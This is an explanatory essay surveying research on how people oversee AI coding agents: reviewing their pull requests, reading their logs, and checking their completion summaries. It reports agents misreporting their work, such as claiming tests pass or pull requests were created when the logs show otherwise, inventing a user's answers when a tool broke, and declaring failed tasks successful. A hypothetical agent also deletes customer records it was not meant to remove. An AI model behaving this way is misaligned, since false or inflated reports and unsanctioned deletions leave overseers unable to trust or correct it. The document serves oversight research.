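That experiment was small and used a small change, and splitting a very large change might help more. Splitting wouldn't obviously help with the web shop, though, because the pagination and the export would each look sensible in its own pull request, and the developer would have to remember the first while reading the second. The experiments do support keeping each change small and taking enough time to review it. Arranging the parts in a logical order, with related code side by side, also seems sensible. Baum and colleagues found tendencies in that direction, but their results were too uncertain to confirm that it helps.

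### Reviewing code that nobody on the team wrote

Participants in these experiments had little to do besides review, whereas supervisors of agents have other work. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025, and most said they never deliberately read an agent's reasoning while it worked. The researchers suspect this is because the developers had split the work into small tasks that finished quickly. The developers talked about reviewing the work afterwards more than any other kind of oversight.

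Developers reviewed code more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions in meetings that relied on somebody knowing exactly how the code worked. Another, who was building throwaway demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild".

Many people felt distant from code they had not written. One spent a long time finding their way around the code to change something as minor as a font size. Another compared reading it to reading someone else's handwriting.

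Each correction gives the reviewer more to read. When a developer asks an agent to fix one thing, the agent may change others, so several participants felt they had to review everything again after each round. A diff between the first and second attempts would reduce this rereading, but it might not reveal every problem, because an edit can break code it doesn't touch.

To get through all this, the developers used shortcuts. Besides taking passing tests as proof, some assumed the agent had done what its plan said. They had often put effort into drafting the plan with the agent, and checking a plan is much quicker than checking code. In the web shop, the plan would have looked right, because "add a download of all orders" is what the developer wanted and apparently what the export subagent was trying to build.

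Others skimmed. One looks through the names and inputs of new functions, asks the agent whether any that seem out of place are needed, and checks that the work matches the agent's stated reasoning. Another has the agent diagram how data moves through a large pull request. This could help with delocalized faults, because a correct diagram of the web shop would show that the export gets its orders from the function with the limit. The developer would still have to trust that the agent had drawn it correctly.

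The riskiest shortcut may be to trust the agent more in areas the supervisor doesn't know well, where careful review is most needed and the supervisor is least able to do it. One participant shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another sends the same request to two agents and feels more confident when the answers agree, but that confidence is justified only if the two are unlikely to make the same mistake.

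Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody could review everything. That is fair to the developers, but the interviews record only what people said they did, so they can't show how many faults the developers missed. Most participants worked for Microsoft, and most had generous budgets and early access to new tools. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks. Someone who returns to the result of a long background run faces a larger diff and is probably more tempted to skim.

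### How much review do agents' pull requests get?

Public records cover more cases than interviews, but in less depth. Much of this research uses AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that AIDev's creators identified agents by their account names, labels that the products attach and details in the commits. Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from more popular projects. About two thirds of these came from OpenAI's Codex, so averages mostly describe how people used that product.

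*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of the pull requests in the subset. AI tools alone reviewed 58.8% of the rest, so a person took part in reviewing only about 16% of the subset.

In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and about 31% of the humans'. The low overall figure therefore seems to come mainly from projects where people review little of anything. The comments differed more than the review rates. In these projects, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% of their comments on human work. Many of the remaining comments were short ones like "thanks", so even these counts overstate how much people examined the code. They may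 also understate it, because they miss anyone who read a whole diff and merged it without commenting.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked merged pull requests written by agents. In mid-2025, more than half had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen toward 14%, the usual figure for human-written pull requests. In 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as the author.

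A returning supervisor is partly an author and partly an outside reviewer. The web-shop developer didn't write the code, and may see it more freshly than its author would. But they wrote the request, and if they have always thought of "test" customers as junk, they will find it hard to question an agent that made the same assumption. Agarwal and colleagues also cite work by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. More pull requests may be getting reviewed while each review becomes less thorough, and counting reviews can't show whether that is happening. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more broadly that this research offers little insight into how individual reviewers judge an agent's output.

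Before reading a diff, a reviewer normally reads the description above it, which the agent also wrote. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) checked how often the description and the diff disagree. Software scored 23,247 pull requests on whether the description's length fit the size of the change, whether the file types it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. By this score, 406 descriptions (1.7%) clearly didn't match. The rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub's Copilot.

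Two of the researchers classified 432 partial or complete mismatches by hand and found that 45.4% of the descriptions claimed changes the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate. Reviewers can use a diff to catch the first problem if they look for each claimed change instead of reading only the changes that are there. Some of these cases are probably closer to unfinished work than to false reports, since the researchers advise reviewers to look out for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". People accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others, so they seem to have noticed many of the mismatches.

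The 1.7% is almost certainly too low. In a sample of 600 that the researchers labeled by hand, the software caught only about 55% of the clear mismatches. It also couldn't have recognized a subtler kind. A web-shop description that promised "a download of all orders" would have passed easily, because its length, its file types and its wording would all suit the change. The only false word in it is "all". (False claims in completion summaries are a related problem with its own evidence.)

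### Can good tests replace reading the diff?

If reviewers miss most of the faults in a large change, perhaps they should stop reading the code and work on the tests instead, as one developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues argued. In this developer's view, if people make sure that the tests capture exactly what the designer wants, the code can be a "black box". The agent can write it in any way that passes, and when the requirements change, people update the tests and the agent rewrites the code.

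Other proposals also remove the human reader. *Who Approved This?* (2026) cites an argument by Monperrus that inspection by agents will replace human code review. Companies currently differ on whether agents can approve code. Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve any, whereas GitHub's reviewing agent can approve them.

The experiments support this view. Reviewers found about a third of the planted defects in large changes, and well under half in the arcade game. Tests work as well at the end of the file list as at the start, and rerunning them after each correction takes little effort, which removes the chore of repeated review. Reading may also focus on the wrong defects. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which 75% of the defects reviewers found concerned how easy the code would be to change later, whereas tests check for wrong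 behavior. When someone can state the correct behavior, a test will usually protect it better than a reader.

The argument depends on how complete the tests are. The developer who supported it acknowledged this, insisting that people must review the tests and take full responsibility for them. Reviewers then have to read the tests instead of the code. The tests may be shorter, but reviewers still have to notice which cases nobody thought of, and a missing test is as hard to see as a missing line in a diff. In the web shop, no test tries the export with more than fifty orders. Asking the agent to write the tests doesn't solve this problem, because an export subagent that misunderstood the task might well write a test that expects fifty orders, and that test would pass.

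Realistic data would help more than cleverer tests. If the developer ran the export on a copy of the real shop and compared the total with last month's accounts, the fault would be obvious, even though nobody had predicted it. The developer missed it partly because the test data was bad, and a team with better data could safely read less code.

Even excellent tests would miss the deleted customers, because tests check the code, usually with sample records, and the code wasn't at fault. Reading the diff line by line wouldn't reveal the deletion either. The developer would need to compare the customer database before and after the run, or read the record of the commands the subagent issued.

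Tests also don't teach anyone how the code works. *Who Approved This?* notes that review is for understanding and sharing knowledge within a team, as well as for approval. A developer who merges the pull request because its tests pass learns nothing about the order function, and will have to start learning it when the accountant asks about the missing orders.

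## What do people miss when they read the agent's log?

The log includes the command that deleted the web shop's customers, but finding it takes patience because it may be among hundreds of other entries and nothing about it looks wrong.

### What a log contains

An agent works in a loop. A language model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then either requests an action or gives its final answer. When it requests an action, software carries it out and passes the result back to the model. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes the resulting log as a series of tool calls, arguments and results, with the agent's commentary in between. A tool call is a request for an action, such as running a command, and its arguments are the details, such as which records to delete.

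| Part of the log | Where it comes from | What the clean-up subagent's log might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Action and arguments | The agent writes them, and the software records what it ran | A command to delete every customer with "test" in the name |
| Returned output | The database or other tool produces it, and the software records it | A count of 31 deleted records |
| Commentary | The agent writes it | A remark that the old test data is gone |

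The recorded commands and their output are good evidence of what happened, while the agent's commentary is evidence only of what it wrote. Output needs some care too, because agents write many of the scripts they run. If the export subagent writes a script that ends by printing "all orders exported", the software will record that line as output, even though the agent composed it.

In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) examined the logs that two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, save by default. Both logs record the user's messages, the text shown to the user, and the tool calls and their results, all with timestamps. They store the model's reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem, only in encrypted form. A supervisor who wants to know why the subagent settled on "test" must therefore rely on its commentary.

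Some displays mix recorded facts with the agent's own account. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface for an agent that operates a web browser, shows the plan, a description of each action and summaries of groups of actions in one column of text, with screenshots in a separate panel. Someone reading the column can easily mistake a description of an action for proof that it worked.

### Three items in the cart

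Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm, all of whom knew about agents, use Magentic-UI for the first time. The participants ran three tasks at once so that they would have to switch between them. They could change the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again.

| Task | Attempts that ended wrong |
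|---|---|
| Put a pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save a list of all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that three items had been added to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

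In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent did not scroll down to the site's appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible on the page. A log has no entry for places the agent didn't look, so the reader has to think of them unprompted. Only one of the ten lists was fully correct, but the researchers accepted some incomplete ones as reasonable.

In the aquarium task, the most common error came when the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six participants. Three didn't notice, and the three who did still failed to find the right price. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. The researchers counted such default assumptions as correct unless the participant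 had specified otherwise, so stricter marking would have raised the error count.

People didn't always act on the problems they noticed. One participant saw that the agent wasn't getting its prices from the aquarium's official website and remarked that this rather defeated the purpose, but decided "I'm just gonna trust it."

These error rates reflect the agent, the person and the interface together. Several participants looked mainly at the final answer, and there was no comparison group, so we can't tell from the study how many faults a careful reader of the log would have caught. The individual cases are more useful, especially the cart, where someone read the relevant entry and it misled them.

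Eight of the 12 said they would like to leave the agent running and come back later. Some found the summaries and screenshots helpful for catching up. But nine complained that the text, plans or screenshots were wordy, repetitive or hard to connect to meaningful steps. One said that if they didn't check immediately, "it's hard for me to go back." In two later studies, the team tried other formats.

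### Mistakes that look like ordinary entries

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a cleaner test of log reading. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real sessions, half of them shown as the plain log of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The questions asked what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. With the plain log, people answered 76% of the questions correctly and took about 100 seconds on each. The researchers were comparing the plain log with a display they had built, so they had no particular reason to make the log easy to read. Still, these readers had an advantage over most supervisors, because the excerpts were short and they knew from each question what to look for.

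Supervisors without a specific question might search the log for error messages, but these are an unreliable guide. In another part of the same research, a developer looked into three failed steps in a long session. One failed because of a temporary limit on web searches, which didn't affect the result. The other two explained why the agent had never produced the web page the developer wanted.

Serious mistakes can also produce no error. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined calls with a wrong but validly formatted argument, such as the name of the wrong city. When such a call went through, the agent failed two thirds of the tasks it would otherwise have solved, and it rarely repeated the call with the right value. The clean-up subagent's command is a mistake of this kind. It was valid, it ran, and it returned a count of deleted records, so a search for "error"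 or "failed" would miss it.

Other faults appear only when a reader compares entries. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to find two figures in a YouTube video and invented them instead. It made a badly formed tool call, which was visible in a single entry. It also kept searching without finding anything relevant, which showed only across the whole run. The paper tests software that reads logs, but people face the same difficulty. Someone who reads only an overview misses the bad call, while someone who checks entries one at a time may see nothing odd about each search.

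The log often contains evidence of a mistake. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A person reading the log afterwards could in principle do better, but people often blame a step that comes after the wrong belief first entered the agent's plan or notes. In the web shop, a developer might blame the delete command, when the mistake began earlier, when the agent decided that "test" in an account's name meant nobody needed it.

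### One step in four

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) measured how much of an agent's log a reader needs to check its answer. Two researchers went through 96 logs of agents carrying out tasks on websites and marked each step a reader would need to trace or verify the result, including the search terms and filters the agent had used and the facts it relied on. The logs averaged 12.26 steps, of which 3.09, about a quarter, counted as evidence. In the other steps, the agent was mostly loading home pages, scrolling, following searches that led nowhere, or retrying failed actions.

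The marking took about 20 hours, or roughly 12 minutes per log, and the markers had a written definition of what to look for. Zhang and colleagues then built a tool that picks out the evidence automatically, which sped up checking in a small user study.

The proportion may be different for today's agents. The agents in these logs got only about 40% of their tasks right, and better agents probably waste fewer steps. The logs were also short. By comparison, the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected averaged 101 tool calls, although half had 25 or fewer.

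A more important limitation is that the definition of evidence suits tasks that end in an answer. Zhang and colleagues left out failed attempts because those attempts contributed nothing to the result, but a failed attempt can be the most informative part of the log for a supervisor. If the export subagent did abandon a query that timed out, a filter that kept only the steps that contributed to the finished code would remove the only record of it.

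### How long would it take to read everything?

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Zhu and colleagues measured a median speed of 46.8 tokens a second for Claude Code and 33.9 for Codex. At a round figure of 40 tokens a second, an agent writing nonstop would produce 144,000 tokens in an hour.

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and found that adults read English nonfiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, convert this to about 5.3 tokens a second, counting a token as three quarters of a word. The reading time for the agent's hour is then:

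144,000 ÷ 5.3 ≈ 27,200 seconds ≈ 7.5 hours

Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the range is from 6 hours to a little over 10.

Real agents pause writing while their tools run. In Zhu and colleagues' collection, tools took about 60% of the time agents spent on requests. The agents wrote 186.9 million tokens in 2,783 hours of work, or about 67,000 tokens an hour, which would take about three and a half hours to read. Some of that output is encrypted reasoning, which made up 41% of Codex's output. If that share is typical, an hour of agent work leaves about two hours of readable text.

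The supervisor would still have to read what the tools returned, which can be longer than anything the agent wrote. In the median step, the model wrote 214 tokens and received 875 tokens of new input, which includes tool output and any new user message. Most people probably also read code and database output more slowly than prose.

Logs from ordinary use are more manageable. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that each prompt to Claude Code leads on average to about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output, or ten minutes of reading. Those figures are from sessions where a person sends a prompt, waits and sends another. In the web shop, three subagents working for two hours each would leave text that takes more than 12 hours to read, even without the returned output.

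Supervisors who read the whole log could also misjudge what the agent knew. When a session nears the maximum length the model can take in, the software replaces the earlier history with a summary, and the agent continues from that. This happened in about one in ten of the sessions Zhu and colleagues collected, and is presumably more common in long background runs. A supervisor who sees their instruction near the top of the log may assume the agent still had it in full an hour later, when it had only a summary.

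### Why people stop reading

People stop reading long before they reach these limits. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) studied four software engineers whose experience on the job ranged from under a year to over ten years. Each used Cline, a coding agent, to write a short script that copied data between Excel files.

All four participants paid close attention during planning. They worked out what the request meant, and three of them carefully read their conversation with Cline and its plan. Their attention dropped once Cline began writing and running code. Two looked around the room until Cline produced a result or asked a question, and one commented, "I'm not reading all of that." At the end they checked whether the Excel file was right and paid little attention to how Cline had produced it.

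They then answered questions without being able to look back. None of them knew how many functions the script contained. Half could explain what its first function did, and half could adequately explain whether it would handle unusual cases.

The findings are preliminary, since the study had only four participants and one small task, an observer judged how engaged they were, and no group worked without an agent for comparison. Not knowing how many functions the script has matters little if the script works. It matters more that participants examined the process only when the output seemed wrong. This happened to one engineer, who then gave Cline clearer instructions until the file was correct. In the web shop, the download opens, the tests pass and the order list shows fifty orders to a page, so a developer with the same habit would never open the log.

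A supervisor who knows what to look for doesn't have to read the whole log. The web-shop developer could search it for every command that deletes, sends or pays for something, and would probably find the lost customers within a few minutes. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* similarly recommends comparing the arguments the agent used with the details in the request. Neither method would catch the export fault, because every step that led to it looks like normal work.

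## How much of the work does the agent's own summary report?

The logs of the web shop's three subagents would take more than 12 hours to read. The lead agent wrote a completion summary that takes a few seconds to read, reporting that all three jobs are done and all tests pass. Anyone who relies on such a summary needs to know how much agents usually leave out and how often they write something untrue. Researchers have begun to measure this by comparing thousands of real summaries with the logs of the same sessions.

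### The SWE-chat collection

Most of the evidence comes from a public collection of coding sessions described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The sessions come from developers who installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves the record of each agent session alongside the code, and chose to publish those records. The collection grew from 5,851 sessions across 205 projects at its first release in April 2026 to almost 18,000 sessions across 707 projects by September.

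These developers are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project. The collection also misses many failures, because developers who throw away everything an agent did never publish the record of it. Few of the sessions resemble a long background run. Claude Code, the most common agent in the collection, typically worked for about 20 seconds before replying, and only about one reply in a thousand took 55 minutes or more. Most of these developers were probably at the screen, and false claims are easier to catch then than two hours later.

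### One action in eleven

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed the first release. They treated the last message of each session as the agent's summary, and a language model split it into separate claims. Simple rules matched a claim to the log if it named a file or command, and a model matched the rest. Omission is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

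omission = 1 − (actions that at least one claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

Across 5,115 sessions, summaries left out a mean of 90.6% of the agent's actions, so they referred to about one action in eleven on average. The median session had 59 actions and the median summary had four claims. If each of those claims matched a different action, the summary would leave out 1 − 4/59, or about 93%, of the actions.

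The researchers also measured recoverability, meaning how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the summary alone. They gave a model the summary and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading files, writing files or executing commands. They scored the list with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the list includes most of the types that occurred and few that didn't. The mean score was 0.20.

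Both figures sound worse than they are. A summary has to be shorter than the log, and Zhang and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the steps in web agents' logs mattered for checking the answer. The measures also penalize short summaries. Each claim can match only one action, so "I limited the order function to fifty" counts for one entry even if the subagent read the file twice, edited it three times and tested it. With four claims and 59 actions, omission can't fall below 0.93, however the agent words them. A list of four correct actions out of 59 gets an F1 of only 0.13.

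The comparison also checks the last message against the whole session. Developers often send several requests in one session, and the last message may cover only the final one. A summary of a background run has to cover everything, so it might omit less, although there would usually be a longer log to summarize.

Omission counts every action equally. If the clean-up subagent took 59 actions, mentioning that it deleted customer records would lower its omission by 0.017, the same as mentioning that it opened a file. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 actions that looked irreversible, such as deleting whole folders, but gave no separate omission figure for them, which would be more useful to supervisors than the overall one. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, omission was higher by 0.016, or about one more unmentioned action in a session of 60. Thin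 summaries are therefore normal and give little warning that something went wrong.

### Did the missing parts matter?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether summaries convey the facts a supervisor would want in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. They gave an agent 37 known problems in open-source Python projects. For each one, they told it in turn to investigate, make a fix, run tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risk. A language model then picked out facts from the record of the agent's work, such as failures, decisions and risks, and turned them into questions, 4,799 of which passed the researchers' checks. The same model answered each question once from the agent's reports alone and once from the full record.

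Accuracy was 92.7% with the full record and 52.0% with only the reports. The agent itself got 93.6% right when asked directly, so it had the information but left it out of its reports. The gap remained for the 30 fixes that hidden tests confirmed. At the end of those sessions, accuracy was 91.9% with the full record and 57.1% with the reports, even though the agent had by then been told explicitly to assess the remaining risk.

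Some of the facts missing from the reports clearly matter. While working on Django, a widely used framework for building websites, the agent noticed a problem with its repair. Users with certain kinds of account who changed their password and then visited from another device could get a server error instead of being logged out. The agent's progress reports didn't explain this. Other questions were about details that few supervisors would care about, such as what each of two test scripts was for. The researchers therefore asked two models to label 200 questions by whether the answer would matter to a supervisor. On the 125 questions that both models considered relevant, the scores were 91.4% with the full record and 55.3% with the reports, so the gap was nearly as wide as before.

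Brevity explains only part of this. When a model that had seen the full record rewrote the reports at about the same total length, the share of correct answers rose from 67.2% to 75.5% on the sessions compared. A better report could therefore convey more in the same space, though agents may not write such reports unprompted.

Often the agent had mentioned the missing fact without giving enough detail to be useful. Two people examined a sample of the unrecovered facts, and each put more than half of them in this category. Adding a bare mention of a fact to a report did not help the model answer. In the web shop, "cleaned up test data" is a bare mention, whereas "Deleted 31 customers whose names contained 'test'" would bring the developer close to asking who those customers were.

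The study's main weakness is that models wrote the questions, answered them and did most of the marking. Neither this study nor the omission study tested human readers. A developer who knows the project might infer more from a short report than a model does, or might skim it and take in less.

Since the agent could answer almost every question, supervisors may learn more by asking it than by rereading its summary. But they can only ask about things they suspect. The web-shop developer has no reason to ask which accounts the clean-up removed unless something in the summary makes them wonder.

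### When the work departs from the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether summaries describe what agents did or what they had planned to do. They reduced the plan, the log and the summary to sequences of action types and looked for the longest shared sequence, meaning the longest list of steps that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. Divergence measures how far the work departed from the plan:

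divergence = 1 − (longest sequence shared by plan and log ÷ length of plan)

Suppose the export subagent plans to read the order code, write the download and then execute it as a trial. It reads the code and writes the download, then writes again to fix a typo and never executes it. The plan is read-write-execute and the log is read-write-write. They share the first two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

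Repair measures whether the summary resembles the plan more than the log:

repair = (sequence shared by summary and plan ÷ length of summary) − (sequence shared by summary and log ÷ length of summary)

If the subagent reports that it wrote the download and ran it, the summary is write-execute. Both steps are in the plan, a match of 2/2, but only the writing is in the log, a match of 1/2. Repair is the difference, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It ranges from −1 to 1, and positive values mean that the summary is closer to the plan than to the log.

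In the 2,646 sessions with a stated plan, mean divergence from the plan was 0.36, and agents never carried out about 28% of the planned steps. Developers were no more likely to change the code afterward when the agent had strayed further from its plan, so divergence was not a sign of bad work. Repair, which is positive when a summary matches the plan better than the log, had a median of zero and was positive in 38.7% of sessions, but it rose steeply with divergence. Summaries matched the log better than the plan when agents did everything they had planned, but leaned toward the plan when agents departed from it.

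Part of that pattern follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, then any sequence the summary shares with the plan is also in the log, so repair can't be positive. But the definitions don't require repair to be positive when divergence is high, so the lean toward abandoned plans is probably real. Even so, it doesn't prove that the summaries were false. There are only six action types, and editing any file counts as "write". A summary could score as closer to the plan just because the agent described its steps in a different order.

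Even so, a match between the plan and the summary is weak evidence that the agent did what it planned. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues assumed the agent had followed its plan. A summary that matches the plan would reassure them, but such summaries are most common in sessions where the agent didn't follow its plan.

### Claims that the log does not support

The problems described so far involve missing information. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared individual claims with the logs by hand and found no support for some of them.

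| Claim in the summary | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Searches through test files, but no command that runs a test |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | Files read and edited and a status check, but no push to the shared copy |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands that inspect an automated check, but none that creates a pull request |
| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, edits to the conflicting files, a commit and a push, so the claim holds |

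The researchers think agents may often believe such claims, because the most common pattern is that an agent reports a plausible end state without having taken the step that would produce it. About a third of all claims were about outcomes, such as a bug being fixed. These are the claims supervisors most need to check, but they can rarely do so directly from a log.

The study can't establish how common unsupported claims are. A model judged the claims that the rules couldn't place, and the researchers checked it by judging 99 of those claims by hand. The model rated 67% as supported, while the researchers rated 36% as supported. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.185, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The study's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims depends on this lenient model, and the researchers draw no conclusions from that figure. The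 hand judgments can't replace it because they cover only claims that the rules couldn't place, which aren't typical of all claims.

### False claims that developers noticed

Developers' complaints offer another way to find false claims. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined the early SWE-chat sessions with a larger set from another logging tool, for a total of 20,574 sessions. A language model searched these for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed nearly half of the episodes for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

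Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes. Typically the agent said that a feature worked, a test had passed or an upload had succeeded, and the developer replied that this wasn't true. Only two problems were more common: breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). One episode could include several problems. In the few episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem unprompted in 3% of cases and after the developer objected in 91%.

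Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became rarer per message developers sent, but a growing share of them involved inaccurate self-reporting. That share may have grown because other problems, such as faulty code, declined faster, not because agents made more false claims. The growth is also uncertain, because inaccurate self-reporting is more common in command-line sessions than in code editors, and command-line sessions became more common over the period. The share rose within both the command-line and editor groups, but by too little to rule out chance.

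Complaints can't show how many summaries are false, because an episode is recorded only if somebody objects in the conversation. If the web-shop developer reads that all three jobs are done and merges the pull request, the session looks like a success. If the accountant finds orders missing a month later, the complaint happens outside that conversation. A developer who notices the fault and quietly fixes it also leaves no episode. Complaints therefore overrepresent false statements that are easy to disprove, such as the claim that a button works when it plainly doesn't, and probably miss many subtle ones. The bias is likely to be worse for background runs, where supervisors see less of the work.

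### Checking summaries that nobody had questioned

The remedy is to check randomly chosen summaries, whether or not anyone complained. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, He and colleagues took 435 reports from randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions, one per session. One researcher compared each report's claims with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the judgments. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records established. Of these, 57 had three or more such claims.

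This is far higher than the 1.7% of pull-request descriptions that Gong and colleagues' software flagged as clearly mismatched, mainly because people here compared each claim with what the agent had done. It is also the best available estimate of how often summaries contain a misleading claim. It may be too high, because an unsupported claim can turn out to be true, or too low, because the researchers counted claims they couldn't settle as neither faithful nor unfaithful. They present it as describing their sample, not the whole collection.

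To see what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues studied 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Several cases show how this can happen alongside real work and passing tests:

- An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." It had pushed to a different branch, or line of work, from the one the user's pull request was tracking, so the pull request was unchanged.
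- Another told a user that a fix was "already on that PR". The pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent made the fix.
- A third filtered the output of a code checker down to one line, which showed only that 236 files had been checked, and reported "All clean." A later check found an error.
- A fourth raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. The search page was still asking for 100 at a time, so the new default had no effect.

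The last case closely resembles the web-shop export. Neither mistake shows up in the file list or the tests. The file count and test results are both real, so a supervisor who checks only those will become more confident in a false claim.

After a user challenged such a claim, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent activity, although half of the cases took under six minutes.

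Checking claims against the log also has a limit, because an accurate summary can still leave out the decision that mattered. If the clean-up subagent reported that it had deleted the old test data, a reviewer would probably judge the claim faithful, because the log records the deletion but not that one of the accounts was in use.

### How serious are the false claims?

Transluce, a research organization, reports a much lower number in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which uses many of the same sessions. It found severe "overselling" in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. An agent oversells when its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than the agent's own evidence supported. One model judged each session, and a second model argued the opposite case before confirming a severe verdict.

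A severe instance had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design choices, but the question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up an answer to each question, saved the answers as the user's decisions for other agents to follow, and presented the user with a summary of them. The user asked where the answers had come from.

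The 1.8% leaves out milder cases. In one, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and it had never seen the link. It had written the code for the link and the update had gone live, so the claim was a reasonable guess, but the agent presented it as a check. Transluce's judge counted this as overselling, but not as severe. The two figures are therefore consistent, because misleading claims are common but flagrant or dangerous ones are rare. A supervisor has to decide which misleading claims matter, and somebody may later rely on one that looks harmless in a pull request.

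Transluce's 1.8% figure may also be too low, because it depends on a model's judgment and the model in the omission study believed agents too readily. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found the same weakness in five older models that judged customer-service transcripts. They rated work as more complete when the agent's messages used confident wording, regardless of the actual outcome. The models Transluce used are newer and had detailed instructions, so they may do better.

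### When the task has failed

The most damaging false claim is that a failed task succeeded. Benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, can test for this directly because software can check the final state of the database or program without relying on anything the agent wrote. Advani analyzed 9,876 recorded runs in which agents from eight model families handled simulated customer-service requests. Advani also analyzed a separate set in which older models worked with simulated apps for email, payments and music. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on controlling robots.

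| Setting | Failed runs that ended in a claim of success |
|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 45% |
| Retail customer service | 47% |
| Telecom support, where the simulated customer can also check the result | 3% |
| Everyday apps, older coding agents | 76% |
| Robot tasks, Codex | 71% |
| Robot tasks, Claude Code | 82% |

The settings differ too much to rank the agents, and the figure for everyday apps covers only runs in which the agent explicitly recorded success or failure. In customer service, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The low telecom figure suggests that agents make fewer false claims when somebody else can check the result, but only one setting worked that way, so other differences could explain it. If checking does reduce false claims, they may be more common in background runs, where nobody checks until the end.

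These percentages are shares of failures, but a returning supervisor needs to know the chance that a claim of success is false. In the customer-service runs, 8,146 succeeded and 616 failed but ended in a clear claim of success. If every successful run also ended in such a claim, then 616 out of 8,762 claims were false, or 7%. This figure depends on the agents' high success rate. If they had failed half of their tasks and misreported failures at the same rate, about 26% of their claims of success would have been false. Supervisors should therefore trust a claim of success less when the task was hard for the agent, even if the message is worded the same way. The calculation is rough because the rate of misreporting can also change with difficulty. On the everyday apps, false claims made up 88% of the failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest.

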